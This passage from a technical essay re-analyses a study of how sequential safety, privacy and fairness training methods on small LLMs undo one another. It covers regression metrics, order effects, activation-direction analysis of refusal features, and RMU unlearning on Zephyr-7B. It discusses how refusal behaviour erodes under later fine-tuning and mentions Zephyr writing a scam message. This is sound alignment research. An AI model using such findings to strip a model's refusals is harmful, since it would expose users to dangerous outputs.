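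There is good evidence that extraction strength is a reasonable choice. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared 12 measures of forgetting, using versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They trained 30 models on data that included the target facts and 30 on data that didn't, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. Extraction strength scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also changed little when they compressed unlearned models to 4-bit precision. It was less reliable when they retrained models on the forgotten facts, because the score often recovered faster in unlearned models than in a model never previously trained on those facts. Even so, it had the best overall rating of the 12.

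### The Relative Regression Rate

To measure how much of the first method's work the second one reverses, Meng and colleagues define the Relative Regression Rate (RRR). Let $S_1$ be the score for the risk that the first method addresses. Then

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{S_1(M_2) - S_1(M_1)}{S_1(M_0) - S_1(M_1)}.$$

The numerator is the part of the first method's risk reduction that was lost during the second round of training, and the denominator is the whole reduction. A value of 0 means that none of the reduction was lost, 1 means that all of it was, and anything above 1 means that the model ended up riskier than it was at the start. A negative value means that the risk fell further during the second round.

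On Llama-1B, the attack success rate was 0.6535 at the start, 0.4670 after DPO and 0.5248 after RMU. DPO had therefore reduced the risk by $0.6535 - 0.4670 = 0.1865$, and RMU raised it by $0.5248 - 0.4670 = 0.0578$. Dividing gives

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{0.0578}{0.1865} = 0.310.$$

Because RRR is a share, it depends on both how well the first method worked and how much damage the second did. DPO was far more effective on Gemma-7B, where it reduced the attack success rate by 0.39, so the same rise of 0.0578 there would have given an RRR of only 0.15.

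### Results in both orders

Each sequence of three scores in the table runs from $M_0$ through $M_1$ to $M_2$.

| Model | Safety risk, DPO→RMU | RRR | Privacy risk, RMU→DPO | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 0.6535 → 0.4670 → 0.5248 | 0.310 | 0.7043 → 0.0722 → 0.0358 | −0.058 |
| Llama-8B | 0.7046 → 0.5289 → 0.4736 | −0.315 | 0.9893 → 0.2418 → 0.0466 | −0.261 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.5685 → 0.4051 → 0.4266 | 0.132 | 0.9841 → 0.1695 → 0.1875 | 0.022 |
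| Gemma-7B | 0.6592 → 0.2673 → 0.2706 | 0.008 | 0.9963 → 0.1890 → 0.0611 | −0.158 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.5718 → 0.4472 → 0.4307 | −0.132 | 0.1866 → 0.1028 → 0.1042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.6807 → 0.5528 → 0.5264 | −0.206 | 0.8367 → 0.1774 → 0.1314 | −0.070 |

When RMU was applied after DPO, three models lost some of DPO's protection. The loss was equivalent to about 23 of the 404 prompts on Llama-1B, 9 on Gemma-2B and just over 1 on Gemma-7B. The Gemma-7B result is indistinguishable from no change.

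Even the rise on Llama-1B is not much larger than chance could produce. If each prompt contributed one independent answer, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 0.035, and the rise is about 1.6 times that. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both models answered the same prompts. But this calculation covers only the randomness of the test, and a second training run might have given a different result.

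When DPO came second, it brought back almost none of the forgotten facts. Extraction strength rose on two models, by 0.018 and 0.0014. Huu-Tien and colleagues likewise found that later training on unrelated text does not restore forgotten knowledge, and PKU-SafeRLHF is unrelated to TOFU's invented authors. The results also fit the geometry in the previous section, which implies more damage when RMU comes second than when DPO does. The support is weak, however, because three of the six models showed no damage from RMU.

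Meng and colleagues count 57 defence conflicts across all 144 compositions. They count any positive RRR as a conflict, however small, if the second method improved its own target. The smallest RRR they count is 0.0004, for DPO after NPO on Qwen-7B, where extraction strength went from 0.0309 to 0.0312. Calculations from their score tables show that 26 of the 57 conflicts reversed less than a tenth of the first method's gain. None reversed all of it, and the largest RRR is 0.798, for Unbias after DPO on Gemma-2B.

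In the same tables, conflicts occurred in 30 of the 48 compositions that began with a fairness method, 18 of those that began with a safety method and 9 of those that began with a privacy method. On Gemma-2B, all four methods that followed DPO raised the attack success rate, though RMU raised it least, so that model's DPO training seems to have been easy to disturb.

### Separating RMU's own effect from its effect on DPO

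Attack success could rise after RMU because RMU undoes the effect of DPO, or because RMU makes any model somewhat less safe, whether or not DPO came first. RRR can't distinguish between these causes. The compositions that start with RMU provide a control, because Meng and colleagues measured the safety score of those models before applying DPO.

The paper does not report the figures below, which are calculated from its score tables. Each is a change in attack success rate, so a positive number means the model became less safe.

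| Model | RMU alone | RMU after DPO | DPO alone | DPO after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | −0.015 | +0.058 | −0.187 | −0.083 |
| Llama-8B | −0.021 | −0.055 | −0.176 | −0.070 |
| Gemma-2B | +0.055 | +0.022 | −0.163 | −0.221 |
| Gemma-7B | +0.023 | +0.003 | −0.392 | −0.407 |
| Qwen-1.5B | +0.007 | −0.017 | −0.125 | −0.129 |
| Qwen-7B | +0.030 | −0.026 | −0.128 | −0.192 |

RMU reduced the safety of both Gemma models more when applied alone than when applied after DPO. Their positive RRRs are therefore not evidence that RMU interfered with DPO in particular. On Llama-1B, RMU slightly lowered the attack success rate when applied alone but raised it when applied after DPO. Llama-1B is the only one of the six models that lost more safety than RMU's own effect can explain.

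The same check suggests a different cause for a much larger conflict. NPO reversed 70% of DPO's gain on Gemma-2B, the highest RRR for either unlearning method after DPO. But NPO damaged the model's safety more when there was no DPO training to undo. It raised the attack success rate by 0.239 (from 0.5685 to 0.8078) on its own, compared with 0.114 after DPO.

On Llama-1B, NPO gave the same pattern as RMU. It lowered the attack success rate by 0.111 when applied alone, but raised it by 0.043 when applied after DPO. So two unlearning methods with quite different losses both weakened DPO on this model, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. But the two results are not independent, because both methods started from the same DPO-trained copy. If that DPO run happened to produce an unusually fragile model, that would explain both results.

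CAT's protection on Llama-1B survived RMU, which lowered the attack success rate from 0.2954 to 0.2335. The problem that arose when RMU followed DPO on Llama-1B therefore depended on how DPO had made the model safer. This is one reason this sequence is a good candidate for the activation analysis that Meng and colleagues later did.

### The order without a conflict can be less safe

RRR is based on attack success for DPO→RMU and on extraction strength for RMU→DPO. The values 0.310 and −0.058 therefore describe how well two different protections survived, and comparing them can't show which order a developer should prefer. To choose, a developer would need both risk scores at the end of each order.

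| Model | Final safety risk, DPO→RMU | Final safety risk, RMU→DPO | Final privacy risk, DPO→RMU | Final privacy risk, RMU→DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 0.5248 | 0.5553 | 0.0657 | 0.0358 |
| Llama-8B | 0.4736 | 0.6139 | 0.2484 | 0.0466 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.4266 | 0.4026 | 0.1064 | 0.1875 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.2706 | 0.2756 | 0.2220 | 0.0611 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.4307 | 0.4505 | 0.1243 | 0.1042 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.5264 | 0.5182 | 0.8049 | 0.1314 |

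On Llama-1B, DPO→RMU showed the conflict, with an RRR of 0.310, but ended with a lower attack success rate than RMU→DPO (0.5248 against 0.5553). Switching to RMU→DPO because of the RRR would have made the model slightly less safe, though the model would also have forgotten more.

This is because DPO reduced the attack success rate much less when RMU had come first. On Llama-1B, the reduction was 0.187 when DPO was applied to the original model, but only 0.083 after RMU. On Llama-8B, it was 0.176 on the original model and 0.070 after RMU. RRR covers only the first method's risk, so it can't detect that the second method worked less well.

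It isn't clear why RMU would have this effect, since its forget set contained no dangerous topics. The effect also didn't appear on the other four models. On Gemma-2B and Qwen-7B, DPO achieved noticeably more after RMU than it did alone.

On four of the six models, each risk ended up lower when the method targeting it was applied first, although one might expect the last method to have the strongest effect. Some of these differences are tiny (0.005 for safety on Gemma-7B), and only Llama-8B shows a large difference on both risks. For that model, choosing the order involves a trade-off. DPO→RMU gives an attack success rate of 47% and leaves about a quarter of the average answer extractable, while RMU→DPO leaves almost nothing extractable but has an attack success rate of 61%.

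### RMU's failure on Qwen-7B

RMU hardly unlearned anything when applied to Qwen-7B after DPO. Extraction strength fell only from 0.8171 to 0.8049, whereas RMU applied to the original model had cut it from 0.8367 to 0.1774. DPO→RMU still looks like a success by RRR, because its value of −0.206 means the attack success rate fell further after RMU.

NPO failed on the same DPO-trained model, lowering extraction strength only from 0.8171 to 0.8153. When applied first, NPO had lowered it to 0.0309. The RRR for DPO→NPO is also negative, so neither composition counts as a conflict. Meng and colleagues record the second method's gain separately, and any gain above zero meets their condition for a conflict. A gain of 0.012 meets that condition even though a developer would regard the unlearning as a failure.

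DPO may have made Qwen-7B resistant to unlearning. If so, the resistance did not extend to Unbias, which still cut the same model's bias score from 0.2936 to 0.0481. Qwen-7B was not inherently resistant, because both unlearning methods worked on it when they followed Unbias instead of DPO.

A simpler possibility is that those two training runs went wrong. The finished models barely differ from the DPO-trained one on safety, and their MMLU scores are within half a point of the original model's 72.3%. Both results would be expected if the unlearning stage had barely changed the weights, either because a setting didn't suit this model or because of a mistake. Repeating the two runs would help settle this. Until someone does, the result is a reason to test whether the second method met its own target after training, but only weak evidence that DPO makes later unlearning difficult.

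### How much the results changed between versions

Meng and colleagues trained each composition once, and they say that readers shouldn't treat the conflicts as stable properties of particular pairs. Their revision gives some idea of how unstable the results are. Scores changed throughout between the first version, posted in May 2026, and the current one, posted in September. Some settings changed too, such as the number of passes DPO makes over its data, which went from one to two.

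The number of conflicts rose only from 56 (38.9% of the 144 compositions) to 57, but many of them are different compositions. The two sets of score tables show 39 compositions that are conflicts in both versions, 17 that are conflicts only in the earlier version, and 18 only in the later one. Roughly a quarter of all compositions therefore switched category.

The first version reported two "catastrophic collapses", in which the final model was worse than the original, but both effects are much smaller in the current version. The RRR for DPO→RMU on Llama-1B is now 0.310 instead of 1.02, and the RRR for Unbias→RMU on Qwen-1.5B is about 0.03 instead of 1.11. In the first version, RMU after DPO lowered the attack success rate on Gemma-2B from 42.8% to 34.2%, but in the current version it raises the rate slightly.

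The settings also changed between the two versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate run-to-run variation. But a developer's settings would differ from Meng and colleagues' too. Llama-1B is the only model on which RMU weakened DPO in both versions, and the size of the effect differed by a factor of three. It seems reasonable to believe that RMU can undo part of DPO's effect on that model, but unwise to rely on any particular figure for how much.

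### What a falling score can hide

An attack succeeds only if the model produces a harmful answer, so a model that writes gibberish scores as safe. This matters particularly for RMU. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, trying 27 settings for each, and RMU still had the lowest utility score, 0.61, compared with 0.99 for NPO. The utility score includes how fluently the model writes when asked about the forgotten authors.

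Some of the apparent safety gains in ConflictEval could therefore be incoherent answers. RMU has no safety objective, yet it lowered the attack success rate on Llama-8B by 0.021 when applied alone and by 0.055 when applied after DPO. Meng and colleagues found that every model's MMLU score after DPO→RMU was within about 2.5 points of the original, which rules out a general collapse in ability. But MMLU is multiple choice, and a model can pick the right letter while struggling to write a coherent paragraph. Incoherent answers can't explain why Llama-1B's attack success rate went up, because they would have pushed it down. Its real loss of refusals may therefore be larger than the score indicates.

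Extraction strength has a similar weakness. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", points out that TOFU was built around a comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. Without that comparison, an evaluation that checks only whether the model can reproduce the text cannot distinguish a method that suppresses the output from one that removes the knowledge. Meng and colleagues' score tables compare each model with $M_0$ and include no retrained model.

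The paper's tables also show that extraction strength can fall easily. CAT trains on harmful prompts and never uses the TOFU forget set, but it cut extraction strength on Gemma-7B from 0.9963 to 0.1427. Its learning rate was 200 times DPO's, so it probably changed the model a great deal. On Llama-8B, extraction strength was 0.2418 after RMU, and each of the four methods applied afterward lowered it to between 0.035 and 0.055, including the two aimed at stereotypes. The score requires every remaining token to be right, so almost any further change to a partly forgotten answer is likely to lower it. The negative RRRs for RMU→DPO may reflect this more than any deeper forgetting, so they are poor evidence that DPO strengthens unlearning.

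The use of harmless facts limits the safety results as well as the privacy ones. If the forget set were virology papers, some of the 404 attack prompts might be about the subject RMU was removing. RMU might then erase more of the model's tendency to refuse those prompts, or it might lower the attack success rate by leaving the model unable to answer them usefully. Results from TOFU can't show which effect would be larger.

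## Tracing the lost protection through the layers

On Llama-1B, RMU made the model slightly safer when applied alone but less safe when applied after DPO. Feature cancellation could produce this pattern, but so could other causes, and risk scores aren't enough to distinguish them. Meng and colleagues looked for cancellation directly by comparing activations in the original model, the model after DPO, and the model after both DPO and RMU. At the two layers they compared, RMU moved activations on harmful requests farther back along the safety direction than DPO had moved them forward.

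This is the most direct evidence for feature cancellation. But about two thirds of DPO's protection remained after the reversal, so the measured shift can't account for all of it.

### Finding a direction for each risk

The analysis covers 11 of the 144 compositions and begins by finding a risk direction at each layer. For safety, this is the difference of mean activations $d_\ell$ from the first section, scaled to length one and written $u_\ell$. The directions for privacy and fairness are also differences of mean activations. To test a direction, Meng and colleagues push activations both ways along it while the model runs:

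$$h_\ell(x) \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell(x) \pm \alpha\,u_\ell ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If the direction matters, one sign should raise the risk and the other should lower it. They measure this with a risk proxy, a score based on the log-probabilities of tokens instead of complete answers.

Good independent evidence supports finding a refusal direction this way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing such a direction at every layer and token position led chat models to comply with harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

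It is less clear what the direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a direction for whether a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it. Adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, but the two had opposite effects in a prompting task designed to separate them. So a push that changes the risk proxy doesn't show which of the two directions Meng and colleagues found.

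### Taking a method's shift back out

The second step tests whether a method's protection depends on its shift along the risk direction. Let $M_{i-1}$ be the model before method $i$ and $M_i$ the model after it. While $M_i$ runs, the experimenter replaces its activation at one layer with

$$h_\ell^{\text{restore}}(x) = h_\ell(M_i, x) - u_{i,\ell}\,u_{i,\ell}^{\top}\big[h_\ell(M_i, x) - h_\ell(M_{i-1}, x)\big],$$

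where $u_{i,\ell}$ is the direction for the risk that method $i$ addresses. Despite the name, this restores the activation's old position, not the protection. If DPO had raised the component along the safety direction from 1.0 to 4.0, the intervention would set it back to 1.0 and leave the rest of the activation alone. The effect on the average risk proxy $\bar q$ is

$$A_{i,\ell} = \bar q\,(M_i^{\text{restore},\ell}) - \bar q\,(M_i).$$

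A positive value means the proxy shows more risk once the shift is gone, so the method relied partly on that shift. Meng and colleagues call the layers with positive values the method's supporting layers.

On Llama-1B, which has 16 layers, DPO's supporting layers are 8–10 and 12–15. RMU's supporting layers are 2 and 11–13, judged by the privacy direction and the privacy proxy. The two methods share layers 12 and 13.

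The contributions of DPO's seven supporting layers overlap, because the residual stream carries a shift at one layer to later layers. The shift at layer 12, for example, includes whatever remains of the shift at layer 8.

The two methods in a composition share about as many layers as they would by chance. Meng and colleagues found shared layers in 10 of the 11 compositions, 31 layers in total. Many of the methods have a lot of supporting layers, so choosing the same numbers of layers at random would give about 28. A shared layer allows them to compare the two updates there, but it isn't a sign of conflict.

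The table also lists the same supporting layers for a method wherever it comes in the sequence. DPO has layers 8–10 and 12–15 on both the original Llama-1B and the model that RMU had already changed. CAT has the same nine layers on Qwen-7B whether it follows Unbias or NPO. Separate tests on different models would be unlikely to match this exactly, so Meng and colleagues may have found each method's layers once and reused them. In that case, the layers listed for RMU may not be the ones it relied on after DPO.

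Layer 2 is a surprising entry for RMU because activations there can change only if training changed weights at or below that layer, and Li and colleagues' recipe for Zephyr-7B edits layers 5–7. Either RMU's target on Llama-1B was layer 4 or lower, or this version edited more of the model than the original recipe. This version might therefore affect DPO differently from RMU as Li and colleagues designed it.

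### Measuring whether the second update opposes the first

The third step projects both updates onto the direction for the first method's risk, which stays fixed throughout:

$$a_\ell(x) = u_{1,\ell}^{\top}\big[h_\ell(M_1,x) - h_\ell(M_0,x)\big], \qquad b_\ell(x) = u_{1,\ell}^{\top}\big[h_\ell(M_2,x) - h_\ell(M_1,x)\big].$$

For DPO→RMU, $a_\ell(x)$ is how far DPO moved the activation for prompt $x$ along the safety direction, and $b_\ell(x)$ is how far RMU then moved it. Their product is negative when the two moves oppose each other. Representational Directional Compatibility (RDC) combines these products over the shared layers $K$ and the test prompts $T$ for the first risk:

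$$\text{RDC} = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in K}\sum_{x \in T} a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x)}{\sum_{\ell \in K}\sum_{x \in T} a_\ell(x)^2}.$$

This is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin that predicts $b$ from $a$. A value of 0 means the second method made no systematic difference to the first method's shift, and −1 means it reversed the whole shift on balance. A value below −1 means it pushed activations past their starting point. The share of the original shift that remains is $1 + \text{RDC}$.

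For DPO→RMU on Llama-1B, RDC is −1.687, so the remaining share is −0.687. If DPO had raised a component from 1.0 to 4.0, RMU would lower it by about 5.1, to −1.1. RMU can remove more than DPO added without targeting the opposite of refusal. In the second section's worked example, RMU erased almost all of a component of 4.0, of which DPO had added only 3.0. RDC there would be −1.29, because RMU also erased some of what was present before DPO.

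The algebra in that section covered only activations on the forget set. RDC is measured on harmful requests, while RMU's training used questions about invented authors. The RDC value of −1.687 is therefore evidence that RMU's update affected prompts well outside its training data and moved their activations along a direction relevant to safety.

For RMU→DPO, RDC is +0.389, so DPO moved activations a further 39% in the direction RMU had moved them. But this value uses the privacy direction and privacy test questions. The RDCs for the two orders therefore concern different risks, and their opposite signs don't mean that changing the order reversed a single interaction.

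The behavioural score had little room to improve further in the second order. Extraction strength on Llama-1B was already 0.0722 after RMU. If the lowest possible score is about 0.03, as the other results suggest, the RRR couldn't have been much below −0.067, and it was −0.058.

The first version of the study placed the conflict at layers 6 and 7 instead. Meng and colleagues found the main direction of each method's activation shift from the original model and took the cosine similarity between the two. For DPO and RMU on Llama-1B, it fell from +0.25 at layer 3 to −0.03 at layer 6 and −0.10 at layer 7. A value of −0.03 is about what two random directions would give. Both the measure and the training settings changed between versions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to think that layers 12 and 13 are special.

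### The pattern across 11 cases

The table below gives all 11 compositions, with the RRR values from the previous section.

| Model | Composition | RDC | RRR | Shared layers | Second method's layers | First method's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | DPO→RMU | −1.687 | 0.310 | 12, 13 | 2, 11–13 | 8–10, 12–15 |
| Llama-1B | RMU→DPO | 0.389 | −0.058 | 12, 13 | 8–10, 12–15 | 2, 11–13 |
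| Llama-1B | DPO→NPO | −1.789 | 0.228 | 8, 12, 13 | 4, 8, 11–13 | 8–10, 12–15 |
| Gemma-2B | DPO→NPO | −0.050 | 0.697 | 15 | 11, 15, 17–26 | 1, 2, 7, 15 |
| Gemma-2B | NPO→DPO | 0.169 | 0.000 | 15 | 1, 2, 7, 15 | 11, 15, 17–26 |
| Gemma-7B | CAT→NPO | −0.099 | 0.222 | 23 | 16, 23 | 10, 11, 13, 21–28 |
| Gemma-7B | CAT→TV | 1.206 | −0.348 | 24 | 5, 12, 24 | 10, 11, 13, 21–28 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Unbias→DPO | −0.054 | 0.048 | 4, 23–27 | 4, 23–28 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 14, 17, 19–27 |
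| Qwen-1.5B | TV→NPO | −0.014 | 0.029 | 2, 14–21, 23, 27 | 2, 9, 13–27 | 1–3, 5, 6, 14–21, 23, 27 |
| Qwen-7B | Unbias→CAT | −2.207 | 0.526 | none | 2, 3, 12, 13, 16, 20, 24, 25, 28 | 5–10 |
| Qwen-7B | NPO→CAT | −1.322 | 0.045 | 12, 16, 25 | 2, 3, 12, 13, 16, 20, 24, 25, 28 | 11, 12, 15, 16, 21, 25 |

RDC is negative in all eight compositions that lost some of the first protection and positive in the three that lost none. If the three positive signs had fallen at random among 11 independent cases, the chance of this match would be 1 in 165.

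That figure overstates the evidence. Four of the negative values lie within 0.1 of zero, where another training run could easily change the sign. Without those four, the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 35. The cases also aren't independent, since DPO→RMU and DPO→NPO on Llama-1B both start from the same DPO-trained model.

Meng and colleagues also selected the cases. Eight of the 11 show a regression, whereas only 57 of all 144 compositions count as conflicts. The most useful missing cases are those where the first protection held. RMU followed DPO on six models, but the table includes only Llama-1B for this sequence. The attack success rate fell on three of the six. If RDC is strongly negative on those three as well, then RMU produces opposition along the safety direction in many models, and that opposition doesn't predict which ones become less safe.

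### The size of the reversal and the size of the loss

Meng and colleagues caution that the magnitude of RDC doesn't directly measure behavioural regression, and their results support this. On Gemma-2B, NPO reversed 5% of DPO's shift at the shared layer but removed 70% of DPO's protection. On Qwen-7B, CAT more than reversed NPO's shift but removed less than 5% of the protection.

On Llama-1B, the attack success rate rose from 0.47 after DPO to 0.52 after RMU. If a method's protection were proportional to its shift along the risk direction, RRR would equal −RDC and the rate would have risen to 0.78, well above the original model's 0.65. If the reversal caused the whole loss, DPO's shift along that direction accounted for only about 18% of its protection (0.310 divided by 1.687). The same calculation for NPO on Llama-1B gives 13%, which roughly agrees.

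The calculation gives an impossible answer for three of the eight regressions, because RRR is larger than the size of RDC: DPO→NPO on Gemma-2B, CAT→NPO on Gemma-7B and TV→NPO on Qwen-1.5B. Even if the shift accounted for all of the first method's protection, the measured reversal would be too small to explain the loss if its effect were proportional. The effect might not be proportional, since a small reversal could switch many prompts from refusal to compliance if they were already near the boundary. Otherwise, something besides the measured reversal must have contributed.

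Much of the mismatch comes from Gemma-2B. Across the eight regressions, the rank correlation between the size of RDC and RRR is 0.40, but it rises to 0.86 without DPO→NPO on that model. NPO made Gemma-2B less safe even without DPO, which is an independent reason to treat this case differently. Still, excluding the case that fits worst out of only eight, after seeing the results, can easily create a false pattern.

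Restricting RDC to shared layers may also hide some of the opposition. On Gemma-2B, DPO relied on layers 1, 2, 7 and 15, but RDC uses only layer 15 because NPO doesn't rely on the other three. NPO could still have reversed DPO's shift at those three layers.

Something like this happened when CAT followed Unbias on Qwen-7B. More than half of Unbias's protection was lost, even though the two methods share no supporting layers. Meng and colleagues therefore computed RDC over Unbias's own layers, 5–10, and found a strong reversal of −2.207. CAT's supporting layers include 2 and 3, and the residual stream would carry changes made there through layers 5–10. A method's own effect comes from its supporting layers, but it can also change the model in other layers.

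This case suggests that one method can undo another even when the two share no supporting layers. It also means the RDC values in the table follow two different rules. Computing RDC over all of the first method's supporting layers in every case would be more consistent, and would add five layers to the calculation for DPO→RMU on Llama-1B.

### How most of DPO's protection could survive

Layers 14–16 of Llama-1B receive everything from below through the residual stream after layer 13, where RMU had reversed the component along the safety direction. DPO's shifts at layers 8–10, which RMU left intact, can reach the top layers only through that stream, so they don't by themselves explain why the protection survived. Whatever protection remained must have passed through in another form or come from DPO's changes to the weights of the top three layers.

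The loss of protection could have passed through the layers along other directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions in Gemma-2-2B that affect refusal but barely affect one another. Removing any of them made attacks succeed more often than removing a random direction did, although directions found later in the search had less effect.

Models may also differ in how much they depend on one direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the difference-of-means direction from the weights of a single layer in three models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero on OLMo and from 100% to zero on Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% on Llama. Llama may have kept refusing because the unedited layers supplied the same direction again.

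DPO probably spreads its effect widely too. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined MLP neurons in several models trained to produce less toxic text. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved activations away from a toxicity direction, while the rest moved them towards it. The overall reduction was the net result of many small changes, and it generally grew from one MLP layer to the next. If safety training works similarly, the layers after layer 13 would add protection of their own.

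Upper layers can also compensate for damage below them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time and found that another layer often compensated for part of the damage. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads but described it as imperfect and noisy.

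The more recent *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) raises doubts about how to interpret such experiments. It treats deleting a component as a push of a certain size, which can carry activations outside their normal range, so some apparent repair might be a response to an unnatural push. Self-repair may be one reason DPO's protection survived, but these studies didn't test it on refusals after unlearning.

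Finally, an average can hide large differences between prompts. RDC gives more weight to prompts that DPO shifted further, while the attack success rate counts every prompt equally. If DPO shifts one prompt by 10 and nine others by 1, and RMU then moves the first back by 20 and leaves the rest alone, RDC is −200/109, or about −1.8, although RMU changed only one prompt in ten. Publishing RDC for each prompt, alongside whether the attack on it succeeded, would show whether the model stopped refusing on the same prompts where RMU reversed DPO's shift.

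### Does the opposition cause the regression?

RMU might reverse DPO's shift and also weaken refusals without the reversal causing the weakening. A large update could disturb many directions at once, and refusals could fail because of one that nobody measured. Meng and colleagues consider a similar possibility for Unbias→CAT: large updates or training noise might disrupt general-purpose activations that the earlier protection also depends on. They present cancellation as one possible pathway, not a universal mechanism.

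Part of the negative RDC might also come from its formula, in which both $a$ and $b$ contain the activation of $M_1$, with opposite signs. If one DPO run happened to push activations unusually far along the direction, and later training of any kind let them drift back, RDC would be negative whether or not that extra push had protected the model. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how large this effect is.

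The safety direction may also change during training, which RDC can't detect. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three models on reasoning and dialogue data and recomputed the refusal direction as training went on. It rotated away from where it started in all three, most sharply in the first pass through the data. In the two Llama models, the rotation tended to increase with depth. Layers 12 and 13 are near the top of Llama-1B, so by the end of RMU the fixed direction may no longer match the one the model uses to refuse.

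*SafeEvo* (2026) reports a related change in Llama-3-8B. After several steps of safety training, the parts of the model that produce refusals had a similarity of only about 0.60 to the corresponding parts of the base model.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples. They measured activations within a subspace of several refusal directions, rather than along a single direction, and recomputed that subspace during training to track its rotation. As the attack success rate rose, activations on harmful requests aligned less with the original subspace, and the subspace rotated. This makes it more plausible that losing refusal features goes with losing refusals, but the evidence is again a correlation. Training a model on harmful answers could change its activations and its behaviour separately.

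The restoration test does intervene on the model, but it answers an earlier question. It takes DPO's shift out of the DPO-trained model and finds that the risk proxy rises. That is evidence that the shift mattered before RMU. To find out whether its reversal explains the regression, an experimenter would need to put the shift back into the final model:

$$h_\ell(M_2, x) \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell(M_2, x) - b_\ell(x)\,u_{1,\ell} \qquad \text{for } \ell = 12, 13.$$

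This returns the component along the safety direction to its value after DPO and leaves RMU's other changes in place. The model would then answer the 404 attack prompts in full. If the reversal caused the whole regression, the attack success rate should fall from 0.5248 to about 0.4670. If the rate stays at 0.5248, the reversal at these layers probably wasn't the cause.

The opposite experiment adds $b_\ell(x)\,u_{1,\ell}$ to the DPO-trained model, which has never been through RMU, to test whether the attack success rate rises. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains how the two experiments differ. Copying activations from a working model into a damaged one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it.

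Full answers matter because the choice of score affects the result. Log-probability is a sensible proxy for comparing layers because it changes smoothly, while an all-or-nothing score would jump. But *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that two common scores, probability and logit difference, gave different results for which tokens mattered most in GPT-2 XL. Another proxy might therefore have identified different supporting layers.

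Token probabilities can also be a poor guide to what a model writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found serious mismatches in models trained to follow instructions. It warns against relying on the first token where refusals are likely. A rise in the proxy for harmful requests therefore needs checking against the model's written answers.

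Even a successful restoration could mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how a direction can have one part that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another that could affect the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along that direction activates the second part, so the output changes through a route the model doesn't normally use. The same problem could affect the restoration test that Meng and colleagues used to choose their layers.

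One check is to replace the entire activation at the same layer and compare the effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an example from a task where a model must choose the right name to complete a sentence. Changing one misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the whole MLP output changed it by only 8%, which is a decrease or an increase depending on the sign convention. A direction that the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole output, so such a mismatch suggests that a direction is misleading but doesn't prove it. Wu and colleagues have argued that such effects can still be meaningful.

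For Llama-1B, a convincing experiment would also push activations by the same amount along random directions and check that the answers remain coherent, since gibberish counts as safe. It would need several training runs, because RMU's effect on a second DPO-trained copy could differ by more than the 23-prompt regression the experiment is meant to explain. Meng and colleagues also tested the idea with a training penalty, based on this analysis, that discourages the reversal. However, the penalty could protect refusals by restraining other changes too.

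## What happens when the knowledge removed really is hazardous

In the experiments that applied DPO and RMU in both orders, the facts to forget were about invented authors. The best-known RMU experiment is closer to the real problem, because Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity documents to unlearn hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. This chat model had already gone through DPO, so the experiment is a DPO→RMU composition. It shows how much of DPO's effect on general chat quality survived, but not whether safety training would survive, because Zephyr's DPO mainly taught it to be helpful.

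### What DPO taught Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 had rated the answers for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. For each prompt, the answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one.

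This DPO run was long, with three passes over the data and about 5,800 updates, so RMU had a large change to disturb. According to the training log in Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card, the loss on the training pairs fell from 0.69 to about 0.005. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of both answers fell, as DPO's loss allows, by about 45 for the preferred answers and about 83 for the rejected ones.

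But little of that change was about safety. Tunstall and colleagues state that they did not consider whether Zephyr produces harmful outputs. Hugging Face also removed the datasets' built-in alignment because the model scored better on a chat benchmark without it. It warns that Zephyr is likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one with a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

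Even so, Zephyr may have learned to refuse some requests. It may have learned this from DPO, if GPT-4 rated some refusals above harmful answers, or from the GPT-3.5 dialogues. If the refusals came from the dialogues, losing them would not count as undoing DPO.

### Chat quality after RMU

Before and after unlearning, Li and colleagues tested Zephyr on WMDP, the general exam MMLU, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers in short conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. They also tried three older unlearning methods on the same model.

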